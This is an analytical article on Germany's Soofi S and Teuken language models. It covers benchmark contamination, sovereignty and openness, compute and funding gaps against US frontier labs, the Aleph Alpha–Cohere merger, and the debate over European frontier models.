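The team had seen no warning sign during training. The model's score on the hardest part of GPQA rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, much like its scores on other tests. The first version of the report had credited the German data recipe for the model's 9.6-point lead over Nemotron on this test.

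The consortium removed GPQA and a group of held-out tests from the results of all 16 models, published a cleaned dataset, and now compares its training data with the test questions directly. Removing these tests raised the averages for Soofi S from 70.1 to 77.3 in English and from 79.1 to 85.3 in German, presumably because they were harder than the rest. The consortium says the ranking of the models stayed the same. The correction didn't change the model, so its scores on the four affected benchmarks remain meaningless.

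Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS told The Decoder that the incident is an argument for openness, since outsiders could find the error only because the data was public. He is right, and a similar error in the data behind Qwen3.5 or Gemma could well go unnoticed. But a routine comparison of the training data with the test questions should have caught the mistake before outsiders did. ellamind, one of the start-ups in the consortium, repeated the evaluation with secret test questions and confirmed the results. This is somewhat reassuring, though two of the four people responsible for the original evaluation work at ellamind.

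### How sovereign is it?

Droste and colleagues count the place of training as part of the model's sovereignty. Soofi S was trained in a Munich data centre that Telekom runs under European data-protection rules. Training lasted from 24 March to 13 May 2026 and used up to 512 chips, according to the technical report. Ermisch gives 1,024 chips, but the technical report is more likely to be right. Almost everything else came from NVIDIA.

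| Component | Origin |
|---|---|
| Data centre | Deutsche Telekom, built together with NVIDIA |
| Chips and the network between them | NVIDIA |
| Design of the model | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, unchanged |
| Tokenizer | NVIDIA's, from Nemotron 3 |
| Training software | NVIDIA's Megatron-Bridge |
| Text in the first training phase | About 82% from NVIDIA's public Nemotron datasets |
| Choice and weighting of the text | The consortium |
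| Parameters | The consortium, trained from scratch |

The 82% figure is the sum of the Nemotron sources that Droste and colleagues list for web pages, code, mathematics and exercises. Even some of the German text is a machine translation of NVIDIA's English web pages. The consortium's members had their own training software but used NVIDIA's because it already supported the new design.

Droste and colleagues give three reasons for reusing a published design. Existing software can run it efficiently, so companies need no special tools. The design is also fast with long texts and many users, and it made the comparison with Nemotron possible. These are sensible reasons for a project that had less than a year. But reusing a design meant that the consortium learned less about designing a model and missed the chance to build a tokenizer suited to German, as OpenGPT-X had done.

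How much this dependence matters depends on whether NVIDIA or the US government could cut off access to the materials. Neither can recall a published design, or datasets and models that others have already copied. A successor to Soofi S is less secure because it would need new chips, for which the consortium has no European supplier, and fresh English text, which the consortium has so far largely left NVIDIA to collect and clean. The consortium has shown that Germans can train a good model with an American company's materials. That ability is useful, but it makes Europe more sovereign in using Soofi S than in building the next model.

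The consortium also distributes the model through an American platform, Hugging Face. INNOQ's *AI News #12*, a German technology podcast, reported in September 2026 that NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face for 13 billion. This adds slightly to the consortium's dependence on NVIDIA, though the consortium could move the model's files elsewhere without much trouble.

### How open is it?

People disagree about what open-source AI means. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It lets developers withhold training data they are not allowed to share, provided they document it. Some Europeans have proposed a stricter definition, under which others must be able to redistribute every token of the training data.

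Soofi S can't meet the stricter definition because of Genios, a commercial archive of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade journals. The consortium has a licence to use these articles but not to pass them on. They make up 1.3% of the text in the first phase. Droste and colleagues disclose this exception and estimate that others could reconstruct about 99% of the mixture.

They also write that Soofi S satisfies the Open Source Initiative's definition. For now this is a promise, since their argument relies on parameters and code that the consortium "will release". In July 2026, according to the project's website, *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models*, companies that wanted to try the model had to apply by email and describe their business and a possible use. In late August, Soofi still described the base model on its model card as a closed beta for selected partners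 and "not an open release". It promised a permissive licence but did not name one. In September, Ermisch wrote that the parameters were publicly accessible, which was wrong, or at least premature.

Instruct and reasoning versions exist only as previews. The two reasoning versions, Isar and Rhine, write out intermediate steps before they answer. In July the consortium expected to release these versions within weeks. On 24 October, Soofi's model card for Rhine still carried the same closed-beta notice, and there is no sign of a general release since.

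Anyone can study the list of Soofi S's training data, including the sources the team rejected, but only approved users can get the model. This is the reverse of the usual open-weight release. The release already helps researchers who want to know how to build a German model, but it doesn't protect companies outside the test group against losing access to an American one.

### After the grant

L3S's *soofi* gives 31 August 2026 as the end of the project, a month after the ministry's funding was due to run out. The status of the planned larger models is unclear. The Decoder reported on 24 July that a model called Soofi L was already in training. But in early September Jörg Bienert, the consortium's spokesperson, told Ermisch only that the partners were preparing the general release of Soofi S and would turn to larger models if the project continued. There seems to have been no new grant or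 finished Soofi L since then, so the 100-billion-parameter model is still only planned.

On 3 October the German company Aleph Alpha, once a partner in OpenGPT-X, released a rival to Soofi S. The model, Kolibri, is a mixture of experts for German and English with 78 billion parameters, about 3.5 billion of them active per token. According to Kumar's *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (2026), the company trained it from scratch in Germany and Finland, and anyone can download it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Aleph Alpha is becoming less purely German, as it has agreed to form a transatlantic business with the Canadian company Cohere (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Aleph Alpha*, 2026). But a firm that wants to run a German-made model on its own servers can already download Kolibri, while it still has to ask for Soofi S.

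## How do these models compare with those of the US frontier labs?

They are far behind, though it is hard to say how far. No published test seems to compare Teuken or Soofi S with a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because both projects tested their models against open models that a company could run on its own hardware. The one direct comparison is the 2024 translation competition, in which GPT-4, by then more than a year old, finished well ahead of Occiglot's German model.

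Soofi S is also hard to compare for a technical reason: Droste and colleagues tested it as a base model, while frontier labs generally sell only finished models. No base version of Claude, for instance, is available for the same tests. A fair comparison would need a finished Soofi S, which so far exists only as a preview.

Computing power, money and the progress of other open models give a rougher idea of the distance.

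### Computing power

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from two steps. To predict a token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. For the two models trained from scratch, this gives:

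Teuken-7B: 6 × 7 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²³

Soofi S: 6 × 3.2 billion × 26.68 trillion ≈ 5.1 × 10²³

The training compute estimate for Soofi S is probably sound. Droste and colleagues report about 253,000 chip-hours, so the estimate implies that each chip performed about 560 trillion operations per second. That is about a quarter of the chip's theoretical maximum, which is believable for a mixture-of-experts model.

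Frontier labs rarely disclose such numbers, so outsiders have to estimate them. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimated that training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 1,000 times as many as Soofi S and 2,000 times as many as Teuken. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the best models of December 2026 have probably used more. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, which is about 20 times what Soofi S used.

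A model trained with a thousand times as much computing is not a thousand times as capable. Soofi S took only twice as much computing as Teuken and is a far better model, thanks to a newer design and more training text. But matching the computing used to train Grok 4 would take 10,000 chips almost three years, if they all worked on a single model and were each as fast as the chips that trained Soofi S. Deutsche Telekom (2025) planned up to 10,000 NVIDIA chips for the Munich data centre, of which Soofi S used at most 512.

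### Money

OpenGPT-X received 14.9 million euros of public money and Soofi 20 million, a total of about 35 million over more than four years. The *Cybernation Deutschland KI Roadmap*, from the German cybersecurity research centre ATHENE, estimates American investment in AI at several hundred billion euros a year, most of it from companies. Even at 200 billion a year, American investment would reach 35 million euros in about an hour and a half.

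A European company is a fairer comparison for the two research projects than a whole economy. Riehl (2026) reports in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that Mistral raised three billion euros in September 2026. That is 150 times the Soofi grant. Yet CFG, a Brussels think tank, judges in a submission on open digital ecosystems that Mistral does not compete at the frontier.

The final training run of Soofi S took 253,000 chip-hours, which would cost only about one million euros at an assumed but realistic rental price of four euros per chip-hour. Telekom's contract, worth tens of millions, presumably also covered trials, further training and the larger models the consortium had planned. At the same price and speed, a run on the scale of Grok 4 would cost about a billion euros, excluding staff, data and failed attempts.

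### What the best models can do

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an analysis by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

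Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's data and found that open-weight models reach a given time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) about 4.4 months after closed ones. The horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one should handle tasks of about seven hours. The horizon of open models has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months, so the gap may be closing.

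There is no such figure for Soofi S. The nearest evidence is its 31% on the programming test LBPP. A long task also requires a model to plan, use tools and notice its own mistakes, and models learn most of that in training after the base model. The finished versions of Soofi S may therefore do better than the score suggests, but the published results give no evidence that they could handle anything close to a working day of software development.

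Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in another way. He took scores from an index that the independent tester Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leaders were:

| Model | Developer | Score | Days since a closed model reached that score |
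|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Moonshot, China | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo (open-weight) | Amazon, US | 323 | 177 |

The lag has been about this long for years. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

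No European model leads either group, and Soofi S is not built to compete with the models that do. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, about 17 times as many as Soofi S uses. At two bytes per parameter, Ergo needs about 2.2 terabytes of memory, while Soofi S needs 63 gigabytes. A large bank or a ministry could run Ergo on a rack of servers. Soofi S makes sense for a customer that could not, such as a machine-tool maker with one good chip.

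Soofi S does lead in disclosing its training data. The Soofi consortium has published the kind of account of that data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with one.

### Who uses them

There is little sign that Teuken is heavily used. In March 2026, OpenGPT-X's Hugging Face model card for the commercial edition showed 898 downloads in the previous month. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one copy can serve thousands of people and automated systems may download the same model repeatedly. Still, 898 is a small number for a model meant for businesses across 24 languages.

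Neither Occiglot nor Soofi seems to have published user numbers. Companies have to apply to try Soofi S, so its take-up reflects the consortium's release plans more than demand. On 19 October, the Science Media Center Germany, which collects experts' comments for journalists, still said that a Soofi model would appear "soon".

Low use weakens the economic argument for these models more than the research argument, because a model protects German firms from dependence only if they use it or could switch to it quickly in an emergency.

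### What became of Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg, was the OpenGPT-X partner with the clearest ambition to sell language models. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, it later moved from building broad language models to specialised applications for companies and authorities. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* that it had raised about 126 million dollars in venture capital. Though large by German standards, that sum is very small compared with the funding of the frontier labs.

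In April 2026 Aleph Alpha and the Canadian company Cohere announced that they would combine, and they signed the agreement on 16 September. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Riehl reported that the deal still needed regulatory approval and should close by the end of the year.

Cohere, a Canadian company, is in substance buying Germany's Aleph Alpha, though the companies describe the deal as a merger. Cohere's shareholders get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. Samuel Weinbach, who co-founded Aleph Alpha and co-wrote the Teuken paper, is to become Cohere's chief research officer.

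Whether this is a loss of sovereignty depends on how the term is defined. For a customer who fears a US government order, a supplier in Toronto and Berlin is better than one in San Francisco. According to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the Schwarz Group, a German retailer, has promised 500 million euros and will run the combined company's products in its own German cloud. The promised sum is 25 times the Soofi grant. But most of the company will be owned outside Europe, and decisions about which models to build may also be made there.

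Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, its openly licensed German model, less than three weeks after signing. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) does not count the model among the strongest open-weight reasoning models, and places its advantages in German, compliance with European law and efficient operation. Soofi S has much the same selling points, and the market for them is fairly small.

### Should Europe build frontier models?

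Christian Cyron and Jenia Jitsev argue for building European models in the Helmholtz Association's *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*. Cyron directs an institute at the Hereon research centre, and Jitsev leads an AI laboratory at Forschungszentrum Jülich, which was a partner in OpenGPT-X. They accept that using American and Chinese open-weight models is legitimate and important, but warn that developers or governments could stop the releases. Europe would then be left with the last generation released, and they see no evidence that anyone can adapt an old model to match a new one.

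A year without access would do much more harm than the nineteen days without Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. If the task horizon of closed models kept doubling every 5.5 months, as in Mozilla's trend, Europe's frozen models would after that year face competitors able to handle tasks about four and a half times as long.

However, a government willing to block access to models could also block chip exports, and a European frontier model would need tens of thousands of chips. Building such a model would protect Europe if foreign labs merely stopped publishing their weights, but it would help much less in a serious conflict with the US government.

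Cyron and Jitsev also argue that nobody can properly assess the risks of frontier models without having built some, because a model's parameters alone reveal little about how it came to behave as it does. The contamination in Soofi's training data supports part of this argument. But that model cost perhaps a million euros to train, so the example does not show whether assessors need to have built frontier models or just smaller ones.

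They want these models to be open, but CFG points out that nobody can recall published weights and that users can easily strip out the safeguards. This hardly matters for Soofi S, but it would matter for a European counterpart to Claude Fable 5, because that model is good at finding software vulnerabilities.

Researchers consulted by the Science Media Center about the German government's agreement with NVIDIA would put the money elsewhere. Two ministries signed a letter of intent on 19 October to develop models for robots and industrial plants, according to ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026). In the collection by Glauner and colleagues, Patrick Glauner of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology recommends efficient models and specific applications over ever larger language models, because German industry has valuable data and high quality standards. Björn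 Ommer of LMU Munich says that frontier language models need far more resources than other models, and that the costs continue after training because the developer has to run the model and keep it secure.

Soofi's leaders take a similar view and say they never set out to build a general chatbot. The technical report partly supports this, since much of its argument concerns the cost of serving many users with long texts. The model's lead over NVIDIA's Nemotron in German also suggests that specialising works.

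Qwen3.5, a general model, is better at German than Soofi S. A specialised model has to beat the best general model that a customer can download, not just the one it resembles, and better general models come out every few months. Industrial data might give German developers a more lasting advantage, because Alibaba and Google do not have it. However, none of the published tests of Soofi S measures performance on industrial tasks.

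Glauner thinks that capital, entrepreneurship and regulation matter more than computing capacity. He is probably right about models the size of Soofi S, since the consortium ran short of good German text before it ran short of chips, but he can't be right about frontier models, given the thousandfold difference in computing capacity. He also says that the NVIDIA agreement's budget, reportedly in the hundreds of millions of euros, is too small. Hintze notes in *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung* that who will own the resulting models is still unclear, which is a large gap in a project justified by sovereignty.

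Andreas Köpf, a German researcher who helped start the Open Assistant project, told Next Frontier (2026) that Europe's best opportunities lie in fundamentally new ideas, not in scaling up existing methods. The editorial in DFKI's magazine leans the same way. New ideas cost less than data centres, but a lab with a good one would still need a lot of computing power to show that it works at scale, and American labs could copy it.

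On these figures, Europe could fund a frontier model, though no single German research grant could. A billion euros for a training run is a third of what Mistral raised in one round. Keeping up would be harder, since a model that matched the frontier once would be months behind by the time its successor was ready. Europe would also have to concentrate money that it now spreads over several projects. OpenEuroLLM, a separate European effort, lists Fraunhofer IAIS, Jülich, Aleph Alpha and the Soofi partner ellamind among its members, but not DFKI, and the Commission is also funding the EUROPA consortium. In July the German government said it hoped that European models would establish themselves in the long run, according to *Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle* (2026), but they won't do so at the frontier with 20 million euros per project.
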